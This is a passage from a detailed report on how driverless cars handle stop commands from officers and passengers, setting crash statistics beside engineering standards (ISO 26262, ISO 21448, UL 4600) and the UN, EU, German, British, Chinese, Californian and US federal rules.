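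The 14 mph figure comes from a model of an attentive driver. In 2022 Waymo introduced a way to estimate how quickly such a driver responds to an imminent crash. Engineers put the modeled driver in the same situation, add the response time and calculate the speed at impact. The modeled driver is sober and watching the road, so this is a higher standard than the average human driver in the crash statistics.

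The result is very sensitive to the imaginary driver's response time. If both drivers brake at 8 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road, slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes 3.2 metres and slowing from 17 to 14 mph takes 1.2. The imaginary driver therefore starts braking 2 metres, or about a quarter of a second, later than the car. A human who responded a quarter of a second faster than the imaginary driver would have done as well as the car, and one who responded a quarter of a second slower would have hit the child at the full 17 mph.

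The comparison also appears to assume that the human driver would have approached at the same speed. A driver who needs one second to respond would hit the child at about 8 mph if he approached at 15 mph, but would stop 1.6 metres short of her if he approached at 12 mph. A careful driver might well have slowed down beside double-parked cars outside a school at drop-off time. Santa Monica Next argues that the car was probably exceeding a 15 mph school-zone limit, though investigators haven't settled that.

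NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) opened an investigation into whether the car showed appropriate caution, given the time and place. A model of emergency braking can't be used to determine that. Waymo's estimate is reasonable evidence that its car responded quickly once the child appeared, but not that the car should have been travelling at 17 mph.

NHTSA is also examining what the car did after the impact. A remote worker called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. The NTSB hasn't yet determined the probable cause.

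### Why a good crash rate says little about stop commands

A car can ignore an officer without hitting anyone. Rivers notes that Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the 11 closed-lane incidents that led to one of its November recalls. Waymo also reported none in the school-bus violations behind its 2025 recall. The federal order defines a crash as a physical impact, so failures like these don't have to appear in the crash data. The collision that prompted the recall over officers' hand signals was an exception.

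Even if the cars often failed to follow orders, the crash rate would barely change. Suppose an officer gives a car an order once every 5,000 miles, as in an earlier example, and the cars fail to follow one order in 50. Over 271.3 million miles, they would fail about 1,085 times. If one failure in 200 injured somebody, that would be about five injury crashes. Waymo had about 182 injury crashes in all, so fixing the problem completely would raise its 82% advantage by half a percentage point.

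The crash rate leaves out the incidents in which driverless cars blocked emergency crews in San Francisco for the same reason. Koopman and Widen (2024) note in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that nobody had definitively shown that any of those incidents harmed a person. They argue that a lower overall risk than a human driver's isn't enough to make a car acceptably safe, and that NHTSA has traditionally looked for specific defects without weighing them against a vehicle's overall benefit. Their argument seems right for stop commands, because avoiding crashes at junctions doesn't make it acceptable for a car to drive past an officer who is signalling it to stop.

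A direct measure would divide the number of stop orders disobeyed by the number given. Operators could use their cars' logs to count the orders the software recognised, and to check how long the car took to stop each time and whether it moved before a valid release. But the logs wouldn't show orders the software missed entirely. To find those, somebody would have to review a sample of the cars' video or compare the logs with police records.

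## What the engineering standards require

Crash rates are weak evidence of whether a car obeys stop commands, so an assessor also has to examine how its makers designed and tested it. Engineering standards, most of them from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), describe how to do this design and testing, and different standards cover different causes of failure. One applies if a car drives past an officer because a circuit failed, and another applies if no component failed but the software misread the officer's gesture.

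### ISO 26262: when something breaks

ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, usually known as ISO 26262, covers hazards that arise when electrical and electronic systems malfunction, including through software bugs. Engineers list the hazards, for which they can use STPA or another method, and give each one three ratings:

- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries).
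- Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and measures how often the car is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous. E4 means almost every drive.
- Controllability runs from C0 to C3 and measures whether the driver or other people could still avoid the harm. At C1 more than 99% of them could, at C2 at least 90%, and at C3 fewer than that.

The three ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D, with the strictest requirements at D. If none of the ratings is zero, adding them gives the same result as the standard's table. A total of 10 means D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Below 7, a company's ordinary quality management is enough.

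Suppose a car is approaching a junction at 30 mph, an officer standing in the junction signals it to stop, and an electronic fault blocks the software's braking request. The officer could die, so severity is S3. If the car receives such signals about once a month, exposure is E3. In a car with driver assistance, an attentive driver can still press the brake pedal, so an engineer might rate controllability C1. The total is 7, or ASIL A. In a driverless car nobody can press the pedal, so controllability is C3 and the level rises to ASIL C. The same fault would also take the car through red lights, which it meets on almost every trip, so exposure is E4 and the level is ASIL D. A team that rated only the encounter with the officer would set the requirements for the brakes too low.

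Koopman and Widen call controllability "potentially problematic" for a car with no driver. A company should not get a better controllability rating by arguing that the officer could jump aside or that a remote worker could step in. A C2 rating would require at least nine in ten officers to get clear of a car they expected to stop, and remote staff can't react in the second or two available.

An unwanted stop needs its own rating, because in that case the driver behind has to avoid the harm. In the simulation of lost remote connections described earlier, following drivers who took 1.5 seconds to react hit the braking vehicle in 27–47% of cases. C2 allows only 10%, far less than this, so a sudden false stop in close traffic is probably C3 as well.

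ASIL D has the strictest rules for development and testing, and a suggested target of less than one dangerous random hardware failure per 100 million hours. At that rate, 4,000 cars driving day and night would have about one such failure every three years. Software bugs don't occur at random, so the standard relies on a disciplined development process to prevent them. The exposure rating ignores fleet size, so a fault that strands a thousand cars at once can get the same level as one that strands a single car.

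ISO 26262 does not cover how well a system performs when it is working as designed. A car with working cameras, computers and brakes could fully meet the standard and still drive past an officer signaling it to stop.

### ISO 21448: a misread gesture

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, deals with hazards in a car where nothing has broken, a subject engineers usually call SOTIF. According to Koopman and Widen, it covers both gaps in the requirements and limits in what the technology can do. Either may stay harmless until a particular circumstance, called a triggering condition, makes the car behave dangerously.

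A gesture classifier might fail when an officer in a long raincoat stands in front of a low sun. That is a limit of the technology, and better sensors or more training data may fix it. If the software discards an officer's order when a bus hides the officer, the cause may instead be a missing requirement.

Teams following ISO 21448 search for unknown hazardous scenarios until they judge the remaining risk to be reasonable. Koopman and Widen doubt that anyone can finish this search before release, because there may be a very large number of very rare hazards. If 10,000 different hazards each appeared once in 100 million miles, a car would meet one of them every 10,000 miles on average, and fixing 100 of them would reduce that rate by only 1%. ISO 21448 allows for improvements after release, but Koopman and Widen object that it still presumes the car is acceptably safe when it is released.

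The second edition, now in preparation, covers remote staff whose advice affects the car's decisions, so it would include a remote worker who wrongly tells a car to pass a school bus. Its scope excludes cyberattacks and deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use. A prankster dressed as a police officer is not clearly included or excluded. The company should analyse this case anyway, because the car has to respond before anyone knows whether the officer is real.

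### AI components and the whole system

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends these two standards to components that learn from data. It covers the requirements for an AI component, the data used to train and test it, and monitoring once it is in service. In an example from Koopman and Widen, software trained on images in which few people wear yellow may not recognise a construction worker in yellow as someone directing traffic, or even as a person.

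A large test set can hide a gap like this. Suppose a team tests its gesture software on 10,000 video clips, of which 50 show an officer in a raincoat. Even if the software reads all 50 correctly, the formula used earlier for stop-command trials supports a reliability of only about 94% for raincoats. The team therefore needs to set a minimum number of clips for each important condition as well as for the whole set. Monitoring the cars in service can then reveal conditions that the test set left out.

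ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (ISO/TS 5083, 2025) covers the complete automated driving system at Levels 3 and 4, from its design to its operation on the road. Developers have to define how much risk is acceptable, set safety requirements, and verify and validate the result. The document also covers conditions outside the car that its safety depends on, such as instructions for first responders and the organisation of a robotaxi service. A company whose plan relies on an officer phoning a hotline should state that assumption and check that someone answers in time.

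The vocabulary fits police officers less well. ISO/TS 5083 defines an "other road user" as someone with no role in relation to the automated vehicle, which appears to include an officer in the junction along with pedestrians. A note adds that such people can influence the car but that the ADS "decides what to do". This describes the car's control accurately, but the definitions have no separate category for someone the car must obey, so a team that builds its requirements from them has to add one.

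### ISO 23793: minimal risk manoeuvres

ISO's *Intelligent transport systems — Minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM) for automated driving* (2024), the first part of ISO 23793, sets minimum requirements and tests for two simple manoeuvres, a straight stop and an in-lane stop. The aim is to stop the car as safely as possible, which may not be the quickest way, and the car may break a traffic rule to do it. Work on a second part, about stopping on the shoulder, began in August 2024.

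Most stop commands fall outside this standard, because ISO excludes temporary stops by a car that can still drive normally, such as a halt for an officer. This affects the design, because the ADS can't automatically return to normal driving once it has begun a minimal risk manoeuvre. If engineers used this manoeuvre for officers' orders, the car might sit in the junction after the officer had waved it on, until a human restarted it.

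ISO also leaves out how the software decides to start a manoeuvre, on the grounds that the industry doesn't agree on how to classify the reasons. A car could pass every test in the standard and still fail to start the manoeuvre when it should. Standards also differ on who brings the car to rest. Brettin and colleagues point out that SAE J3016 specifies a user or the ADS, while ISO 21448 doesn't specify anyone. A company that uses remote drivers should settle this in writing, since the remote driver and the ADS could each rely on the other to stop the car.

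### Emergency stop controls

Of the standards covered here, the one for slow shuttles has the most explicit rules on passenger stop controls. ISO 22737, *Intelligent transport systems — Low-speed automated driving (LSAD) systems for predefined routes* (2021), covers Level 4 vehicles that travel at no more than 32 km/h (20 mph) on set routes. Passengers must have an emergency stop button that is visible, accessible and easy to understand. A remote dispatcher can also order an emergency stop.

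When either of them does, the vehicle brakes to a stop at up to 4.9 metres per second squared, or more gently if it detects standing passengers. It notifies the dispatcher of what has happened and warns people outside, for example with hazard lights. It must remain stopped until the dispatcher confirms that it may return to service. A recorder must keep data from at least 30 seconds before the event, and if its memory is full, the vehicle can't start driving again until someone has saved the data.

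These rules cover every stage of a passenger's stop command, including the hold and the release, but they leave gaps. The standard's state diagram includes a transition to an emergency stop from normal driving but not from a minimal risk manoeuvre, so designers have to decide what the button does if the shuttle is already pulling over. Its table of contents lists tests for pedestrians, cyclists and minimal risk manoeuvres, but no separate test of the emergency stop. Only passengers and the dispatcher can trigger that stop, so an officer outside the shuttle has no equivalent way to stop it.

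An immediate stop is acceptable because the speed limit is low. A shuttle braking from 20 mph as hard as permitted stops in about 8 metres and less than two seconds. An immediate stop is more dangerous in fast traffic, so the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium recommended first looking for a place to stop outside the traffic lanes. It agreed with ISO that passengers should always have access to the control, but left open whether they should be able to cancel a stop once it has begun.

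The rules for factory machines are stricter. IEC 60204-1, a standard for machines' electrical equipment, defines three stop categories. Category 0 immediately cuts power to the moving parts. Category 1 brings the machine to a controlled stop and then cuts the power. Category 2 is also a controlled stop but leaves the power on. An emergency stop must be Category 0 or 1, and resetting the button must not by itself restart the machine.

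That last rule suits a driverless car well, but the categories are a poorer fit. Cutting all power at 65 mph could disable the steering. After the car has stopped, it still needs power for its hazard lights, its cameras and the passenger's call for help. A sensible emergency stop would brake under control, then cut power to the drive motor alone and apply the parking brake. When an officer raises a palm, the car should make something closer to a Category 2 stop, since it must be ready to move when the officer waves it on. WardsAuto compares passenger stop features to the stop or call buttons in a lift, but a car that stops in traffic can be hit from behind.

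### Which edition applies

ISO is revising several of these documents, so an assessor should ask which edition a company has followed. Companies normally follow the 2018 edition of ISO 26262. ISO opened a 12-week ballot on a draft of Part 8 of the next edition on 14 October 2026, and UL's *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) forecast that the full edition would appear in 2027. ISO 21448 dates from 2022, and its successor reached the working-draft stage in July. ISO registered a revision of ISO/TS 5083 in December 2025, seven months after publishing it. In June 2026 work began on two reports, one about applying ISO/PAS 8800 to automotive cases and the other called *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*.

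New editions may not apply to existing cars. ISO/TS 5083 exempts any automated driving system that was in operation or under development before April 2025, which probably includes the systems in all the large US robotaxi fleets. ISO 26262 has a similar exemption but covers later alterations. A company can still choose to follow a newer document, and an assessor can reasonably ask why it hasn't.

### A safety case for obeying an officer

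UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles whose third edition appeared in 2023, requires a safety case. Koopman and Widen quote the standard's definition of a safety case as a structured argument that makes "a compelling, comprehensible, and valid case" that a system is safe for a given use and environment. The company makes a claim, breaks it into smaller claims and supplies evidence for each. It should also look for defeaters, which are doubts that would make the argument fail if true.

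For stop commands, the top claim might be: "Within its operational design domain, the car stops before reaching an officer who signals it to stop, and stays stopped until it receives a valid release, on at least 99.9% of occasions." A short case could look like this:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Doubt that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The software recognises the order in time | 2,995 trials without a failure, drawn in proportion to real conditions | Police in a new city wear a uniform that was not in the trials |
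| The planner ranks the order above the traffic light and other goals | Tests with a green light and with a bus waiting behind; a review of each written exception | An update elsewhere in the software upsets the ranking, as in the school-bus recall |
| The brakes respond despite any single fault | ISO 26262 analysis to ASIL D; tests with one brake, power supply or computer disabled | Both brake systems depend on the same fuse |
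| The car stays stopped until a valid release | Trials with the officer hidden for several minutes; logs of every release | The software deletes the order when it loses track of the officer |

The evidence for each row isn't enough by itself to support the top claim. If each of the four steps works 99.9% of the time and their failures are unrelated, the car succeeds only about 99.6% of the time. To support the top claim row by row, each step would have to be about 99.975% reliable, and showing that would take some 12,000 trials per step without a failure. It takes fewer trials to test the whole sequence 2,995 times, from the raised arm to the release, and count a failure at any step as a failure of the trial. Engineers can still use the separate rows to decide where to look for weaknesses that the complete trials don't expose.

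The fourth row shows how one doubt can invalidate the whole case. If every trial used an officer in plain view, the first three sub-claims could be true and thoroughly tested, but the top claim would still be false as soon as a passing bus hid the officer. That seems to be what happened in the collision behind Waymo's November recall, if the published accounts are right. More trials with a visible officer wouldn't fix the argument. The company would have to withdraw the claim, change the software or the operating area, and test again with the officer hidden.

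UL 4600 also requires companies to keep checking their claims in service, using measurements called safety performance indicators. One indicator could be the percentage of officers' orders after which a car moves before a valid release. If reviewers examine video of 1,000 orders and find five such cases, the 99.9% claim is very probably false, even if nobody was hurt.

An important weakness of the standard is that the people who write the safety case also decide what "safe" means in it. An assessor should therefore read the top claim before the evidence. "The car responds appropriately to officers" would be much easier to support than the claim above, but a police department would learn very little from it.

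### Should the standards be compulsory?

Companies in the United States can largely choose whether to follow these standards. In *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman*, Koopman (2023) urged Congress to require companies to conform and to let them certify this themselves. His list included ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and UL 4600, along with standards for cybersecurity and road testing. He argued that commercial pressure rewards companies for cutting corners, and that other industries with life-critical computers, such as aviation, have found no other workable way to achieve safety. He is the primary author of UL 4600, so he isn't a neutral judge of its value, but his proposal drew on one the US Department of Transportation published in 2020.

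Part of his argument is out of date. He told Congress in 2023 that no independently vetted data showed a safety benefit from automated driving, but the IIHS study of Waymo's cars has since provided some. Waymo achieved its low crash rate without being federally required to follow these standards. A law could also hold companies to an old edition of the standards, and a company could satisfy an auditor with paperwork even if its cars failed to stop. The argument for a requirement is stronger where crash data are weakest, as with stop commands, because a company writing a safety case would at least have to state what its cars are supposed to do. This would help less if companies certified themselves and no one outside could read the safety case.

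### What should "safe" mean?

ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 both define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and harm means physical injury or damage to people's health. Koopman and Widen consider this too narrow for a car without a driver. Engineers usually examine hazards separately, so they can miss a pattern across them. In one of Koopman and Widen's hypothetical cases, automation halves total road deaths but doubles pedestrian deaths. Many people would reject that outcome despite the lower total.

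They propose calling a system acceptable if it meets a set of safety constraints, only some of which limit risk. Other constraints could require a car to leave the travel lanes when a fire engine approaches with its siren on, whatever collision risk the software estimates, or to avoid a street where another robotaxi is already stuck. They also define loss to include harm to society, which would cover a blocked ambulance even if nobody could prove that the delay injured the patient.

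The industry might reply that the existing definition, the absence of unreasonable risk, could be broad enough if companies applied it broadly. ISO 26262 leaves "unreasonable" to society's moral judgement, and Waymo, which still uses this definition, includes traffic rules and impeded progress as well as collisions in its twelve release criteria. Koopman and Widen answer that a company seeking to comply cheaply will choose the narrowest reading. Waymo doesn't publish its targets, so outsiders can't tell how broadly it reads the term.

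Constraints are also difficult to apply, because no recognition software is perfect. "Always stop for an officer" can't be tested until someone sets a tolerated failure rate, and choosing that rate is a judgement about risk. Constraints work better for deliberate design choices. Koopman and Widen cite a driving system whose makers programmed it to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph, which led to a recall. They argue that such a system would be unacceptable even if rolling through reduced rear-end collisions. Similarly, a company can promise not to write software that detects an officer and drives on to save time, even though it can't promise that its cameras will detect every officer.

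## What laws and regulators require

Traffic law has for decades had a category for people whom road users must obey, though ISO's vocabulary has no such category for driverless cars. Under the 1968 UN Convention on Road Traffic, road users must follow the instructions of an authorised official directing traffic, even when they contradict a sign or signal. The official must be identifiable from a distance, according to *Automated Driving Roles*, a glossary of legal terms on NewlyPossible.org.

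The convention was written for human drivers. Its newer provision on automated driving treats the requirement for a driver as satisfied while an ADS operates within the rules, but doesn't make the ADS a driver. The convention therefore doesn't settle who has broken the law if a driverless car passes an officer who is signalling it to stop. National and state laws have to settle that, as well as who else may stop the car, how it must respond and what happens if it can't.

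### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle standards adopted its first rules for fully automated driving. The rules are in two parallel texts because countries regulate vehicles under two treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 is mainly for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale and accepts approvals granted elsewhere. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26) has no legal effect until a country writes it into its own law, and it also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

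The United Nations (2026) treaty notice, dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object to Regulation 185. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027, except in countries that object or opt out. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* put the rules' expected start about a month after its publication, which is too early for Regulation 185.

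The basic requirement is that an automated driving system (ADS) be free from unreasonable safety risk and drive at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. How an authority should judge this is left largely to a separate guidance document, which can explain the rules but can't add obligations. That document may be adopted in March 2027, according to *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, so the first companies to apply for approval may have to work from a draft.

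### What the UN rules say about stopping

Passengers in a driverless vehicle without a driver's seat must at least be able to request a stop, according to All About Industries' *UN Adopts Regulations for Automated Vehicles*. Waymo, Zoox and Tesla already let passengers do this. But a right to request a stop is weaker than a right to have the car stop within a set time. A car that accepts the request and then spends three minutes looking for a parking space could arguably comply.

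In a vehicle with driving controls, a person may instead ask the ADS to deactivate so that they can drive. This differs from a stop command, and the ADS shouldn't always comply, since the person may be drunk or sitting in the back. In September, four countries and a European safety group warned that people could misread the new text as requiring the ADS to start deactivating whenever a user asks. Under their proposed correction, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, an ADS that doesn't depend on a human fallback would begin handing over only if it determined that the user was available to drive.

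The UN texts use the term "road-safety agent" for police and other responders but don't define it. *Automated Driving Roles* infers from the context that it covers officials who direct traffic, enforce traffic law or manage incidents. The term may not cover flaggers employed by construction companies, although they direct a good deal of traffic.

A British proposal for the guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, says the ADS must have strategies to detect and respond to an agent's instructions, such as orders to pull over, stop after a collision, move out of the way, avoid a road or not overtake. An order not to overtake would cover the traffic break on I-280. The agent may give these instructions with lights, sirens, audio messages or written signs. The summary doesn't mention hand signals, which were the subject of Waymo's November recall. Hand signals may still count, since the methods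 listed are only examples, but the guidance ought to name them.

The same proposal would let a manufacturer rely on remote staff, or on letting the agent drive the car. Both can work once a car has stopped, but neither helps an officer when a moving car hasn't detected their raised palm. An authority should therefore ask for separate evidence about moving cars.

If the car can't continue, it must fall back to a "mitigated risk condition", which is roughly what SAE International calls a minimal risk condition. The UN rules specify when the car must do this but not how or where. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) describes proposed guidance under which the car should end up fully stopped with the parking brake on, whether in its lane, on the shoulder, off the highway or in a parking spot. It also describes a separate SAE proposal, which would clarify that a car that has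 left its operational design domain must at least aim for a safe place that complies with traffic rules, whether or not it has a human fallback user.

Manufacturers have to report when a car fails to reach a mitigated risk condition that it needed to reach. But SAE pointed out in April that they don't have to report when a car completes a stop in an unsafe place, or when it conflicts with other traffic on the way there, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The regulation doesn't define an unsafe place to stop.

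Suppose a fleet needs 1,000 fallback stops in a year. Its cars fail to complete five of them, and another 50 end on tram tracks or in front of fire stations. Under this clause, the company must report the five failures, but not the other 50 unless something else, such as a crash, makes them reportable. A company could most easily reduce its reports by having its cars stop in their lanes every time. Another UN requirement discourages this by prohibiting unreasonable disruption to traffic, but it depends on someone noticing the disruption.

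### The safety case, tests and reports

Under both UN texts, the manufacturer needs an audited safety management system covering the whole life of the ADS. It must also write a safety case, have it independently reviewed, and support it with simulation, track tests and road tests. Proposed guidance would have the manufacturer find the root cause of any collision the car has during this testing. If the ADS contributed, the manufacturer would have to show before approval that it had dealt with the problem.

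The assessors then run confirmatory tests. They may choose scenarios based on the claims in the safety case, and may test inside the operational design domain, at its edge or beyond it. Some of these tests can be virtual, so a weak simulator could undermine both the company's evidence and the assessors' check of it.

Regulators have not settled how much testing is enough. Under one European Commission proposal, manufacturers should justify the number of fallback scenarios they test, but it drops an earlier reference to statistical methods for choosing sample sizes. An assessor who wants evidence of 99% reliability can still ask for the 299 failure-free trials calculated earlier, but a company could reply that the rules don't require them.

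A more basic problem is that the requirements and assessment provisions in Regulation 185 don't fully match. In a paper for the October meeting of the UN's working group, Britain listed requirements that have no matching provision for assessment, which makes them easy to neglect, and assessment provisions that match no requirement.

Once the cars are in service, manufacturers must report accidents, critical situations, system errors and safety-relevant software problems. They must also regularly report mileage and operating time, which NHTSA's crash-reporting order doesn't require. Regulators could then calculate incident rates for every company, not just those that choose to publish their mileage. The cars must store safety-relevant data, but who may read it depends on national law.

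The UN's working group has left several matters, including remote support, for its next phase, which begins with a meeting in The Hague this month. Britain has suggested considering requirements for how a car behaves when the remote help it expects doesn't arrive, as happened in the San Francisco blackout. It has also raised the question of what duties apply after a car has reached its mitigated risk condition. Japan wants the group to examine end-to-end driving software because its decisions are hard to trace after an accident.

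Japan has proposed a lamp to show that a vehicle is driving itself. GlobalAutoRegs reports that about 70% of people surveyed in Japan, Britain, the United States and Germany supported some external sign of this. A police officer who saw the lamp would know that it is pointless to signal to the person in the front seat.

### The European Union and Germany

The EU has had its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022, set out in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022; consolidated version dated 24 March 2026). The regulation recognises an on-board operator, who rides in the vehicle without driving it, and a remote intervention operator. According to *Automated Driving Roles*, the on-board operator may deactivate the automated driving system or request a minimal risk manoeuvre, and the remote operator may do the same when it is safe.

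Under SAE's definitions, a remote assistant gives advice to help a trip continue. EU law fills a gap in those definitions by treating ordering a stop as part of the remote operator's job, while the automated driving system (ADS) still does the driving. The car may leave a minimal risk condition only after its own checks or an operator confirm that the cause has gone.

In its latest amendment, the European Commission redefined automated valet parking to include systems that use sensors in the car park for part of the driving. A stop command in such a system may have to travel between the building and the car, so engineers need to include that link when they trace the command's path.

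EU approval rules don't specify who pays a traffic fine. Croatia, for example, generally makes the company that owns a fully automated public transport vehicle responsible for its offences. In Germany, the manufacturer is responsible for the vehicle's approval, while the vehicle's keeper must maintain its safety and ensure that somebody carries out the technical supervision duties.

Germany's Road Traffic Act defines the technical supervisor as a natural person who can deactivate the car while it is operating. After deactivation, the car must bring itself to a minimal risk condition, which the act describes as a standstill in the safest possible place with the hazard lights on. Which place is "safest possible" is a matter of judgement, but a court could apply the standard to a car that stopped in a live lane beside an empty shoulder.

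The act also requires a stable radio link to the supervisor, and a car that loses the link must reach a minimal risk condition by itself. This is sensible for one car, because a supervisor who can't reach a car can't deactivate it. In a fleet, however, a network failure makes every car stop at about the same time. The Wuhan outage may have begun in a similar way, though its cause isn't established. An operator in Germany therefore needs to show that its cars can all find somewhere to stop without blocking the same streets.

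Germany regulates remote driving under a separate trial scheme that runs until the end of November 2030. Under that scheme, a person driving remotely is legally the driver while in control, so they must obey an officer's order much as someone at the wheel would.

### Britain

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, an "authorised self-driving entity" is responsible for how a car behaves while it is driving itself. If nobody on board is in charge, a licensed operator must detect and respond to problems during the journey.

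If a car drives past a constable who has signalled it to stop, the self-driving entity would be responsible. If the car stops correctly but then blocks the road for an hour because nobody answers its calls, the licensed operator would have to explain why. Responsibility may be harder to assign when a remote worker wrongly tells the software to continue, since both the software and the staff contributed.

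The self-driving entity faces civil sanctions, and the government can vary, suspend or withdraw its authorisation. Special inspectors can investigate what went wrong in an incident without assigning blame, which may make companies more willing to share logs. An injured person can claim directly from the insurer if the car was driving itself.

The act requires ministers to publish a statement of safety principles, written with the aim that authorised vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and that roads will be safer with these vehicles than without them. A car can't meet this standard merely by being safer than the average driver, because that average includes drunk drivers. The wording sets no numerical threshold, so authorities will still need to decide how often a careful driver misses an officer's signal.

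The full authorisation system isn't in force yet, but companies can apply for permits to run automated passenger services under a pilot scheme. A permit doesn't by itself make its holder an authorised self-driving entity or a licensed operator, so passengers can't assume that all the duties set out in the act already protect them.

### China

China has issued a mandatory national standard, GB 44721-2026, with safety requirements for Level 3 and Level 4 systems. In January its representative told the UN's working party that the national rules build on the UN draft and add more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). China appears to be moving towards more prescriptive rules than the UN's.

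The standard distinguishes drivers, fallback users and passengers, but the duty to intervene comes mainly from separate rules for pilot schemes. In the national pilot, a safety operator monitors the vehicle and takes over when necessary. The manufacturer and the organisation that will use the vehicle apply jointly to take part, and the manufacturer must maintain safety monitoring and an emergency response throughout the pilot.

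Beijing's rules, in force since April 2025, provide for staff who monitor cars through a remote platform and can take over the driving when the platform, the car or the traffic situation requires it. On paper, these workers have far more power to stop a car than Waymo's remote assistants, who only advise the software, but they need a working connection to use it. The company running a Beijing pilot has to show that it can bear liability and has a plan for emergencies. An assessor should check that the plan covers the loss of the remote platform.

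### California

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a driver, driverless testing and deployment. To deploy cars, a company must meet conditions on its safety case, reporting, financial responsibility and dealings with first responders.

California's Assembly Bill 1777, passed in 2024, lets emergency officials send a company an electronic message marking an area that its cars must leave or avoid. The company then has two minutes to instruct its fleet. A car driving at 25 mph covers about 1.3 kilometres in that time, so some cars may reach the scene before they receive the instruction. The message works best at keeping later cars away, which San Francisco's experience suggests is often worthwhile.

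The law also requires a dedicated telephone line for responders and a two-way voice link in each driverless car. Under the DMV's new rules, a company must answer a first responder's call within 30 seconds. During the San Francisco blackout, one caller waited 53 minutes. A company that meets the limit on an ordinary day could miss it badly when hundreds of cars stall at once, so the DMV should check response times on the worst days as well as the average.

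Since July 2026, California police have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer when they see a driverless car break a traffic law, because there is no driver to ticket. The notice puts the violation on record with the DMV, which can restrict or suspend the company's permit. California has also introduced penalties for blocking emergency responders, and its regulators have banned Waymo from freeways.

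These notices could partly fill a gap in crash records, because an officer can report a disobeyed order even when nobody was hurt. They will still miss many cases, since an officer at a fire may have no time for paperwork. Nobody counts the orders that cars obeyed, so a rise in notices could mean only that there are more cars.

The new rules distinguish between remote drivers and remote assistants. Remote drivers must be identified, trained and available to the police. The DMV dropped a proposal to require an individual permit for each assistant but kept requirements for assistants' qualifications, training and records. That seems a reasonable compromise, provided the records include the assistant's instructions to the car.

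Other states assign responsibility differently. In Texas, the engaged ADS is legally the vehicle's operator, but citations generally go to the vehicle's owner or to the company with the commercial authorisation. Police in Austin and San Francisco could therefore have to complete different paperwork for the same mistake by a Waymo car.

### The US federal government

No federal authority approves a car before it goes on sale in the United States. The manufacturer certifies that the car meets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and NHTSA can investigate afterwards and seek a recall if it finds a defect. These standards mostly cover equipment, such as brakes and airbags, and don't cover whether software recognises an officer.

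They also generally define a driver as the person sitting immediately behind the steering control. By that definition, a Cybercab has no driver. In 2016 NHTSA agreed to treat Google's software as the driver of one proposed design, but it limited the interpretation to that design and didn't change the definition.

The United States supported the UN rules, but they don't yet bind American robotaxi companies. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that a country that supports a global regulation is expected to begin a process for adopting all or part of it. If the country decides it can't, it has to tell the UN forum why. NHTSA asked for comments on conflicts with existing US standards and the effect on innovation, among other things.

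In a country with type approval, an official has to accept the safety case before the car is sold. Under self-certification in the United States, a company could certify that its own safety case was good enough, and NHTSA might not read it until something had gone wrong. The independent review in the UN text and publication of at least the main claims would therefore be more important in the United States.

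NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance, which companies may ignore. It opened a public docket on 31 July 2026 and plans to take comments for a year, so the final document is unlikely before the second half of 2027. Possible chapters cover emergency responders, remote assistance, work zones, safety cases and behaviour after a crash. Together, these topics include most of the stop-command failures described so far. The House of Representatives passed a driverless-car bill, the SELF DRIVE Act, in 2017, but it never became law.

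### The rules side by side

| Rules | Who may order a stop | How the car must respond | If it can't comply or continue | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 and GTR 26 | Passengers by request; "road-safety agents" | Makers need a strategy for detecting and following agents' instructions | Mitigated risk condition; proposed guidance lets remote staff or the agent help | Manufacturer |
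| EU | On-board and remote operators; police under national law | Minimal risk manoeuvre at an operator's request | Stays stopped until its own checks or an operator clear it | Manufacturer for approval; national law for offences |
| Germany | Police; technical supervisor | Stops in the safest possible place when deactivated | Same stop if the radio link fails | Manufacturer, keeper and technical supervisor |
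| Britain (not fully in force) | Police | Drives safely and legally | Licensed operator has to detect the problem and respond | Self-driving entity for driving; operator for oversight |
| China | Police; safety operators in pilots | National standard for Levels 3 and 4 | Safety operator or, in Beijing, remote staff take over | Manufacturer and the organisation using the vehicle |
| California | Police; emergency officials by electronic message | Obeys traffic law; company redirects its fleet within two minutes | Company answers responders within 30 seconds | Manufacturer holding the permit |
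| US federal | Left to state law | No specific standard | NHTSA can investigate and seek a recall | Manufacturer, which certifies its own vehicles |

In Japan, if the chief supervisor of a driverless service is monitoring remotely, the operator must have designated someone to travel to the scene of a crash or incident and make the road safe. During the San Francisco blackout, cars that couldn't move needed this kind of in-person help at least 63 times.

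### Should the law set outcomes or fixed tests?

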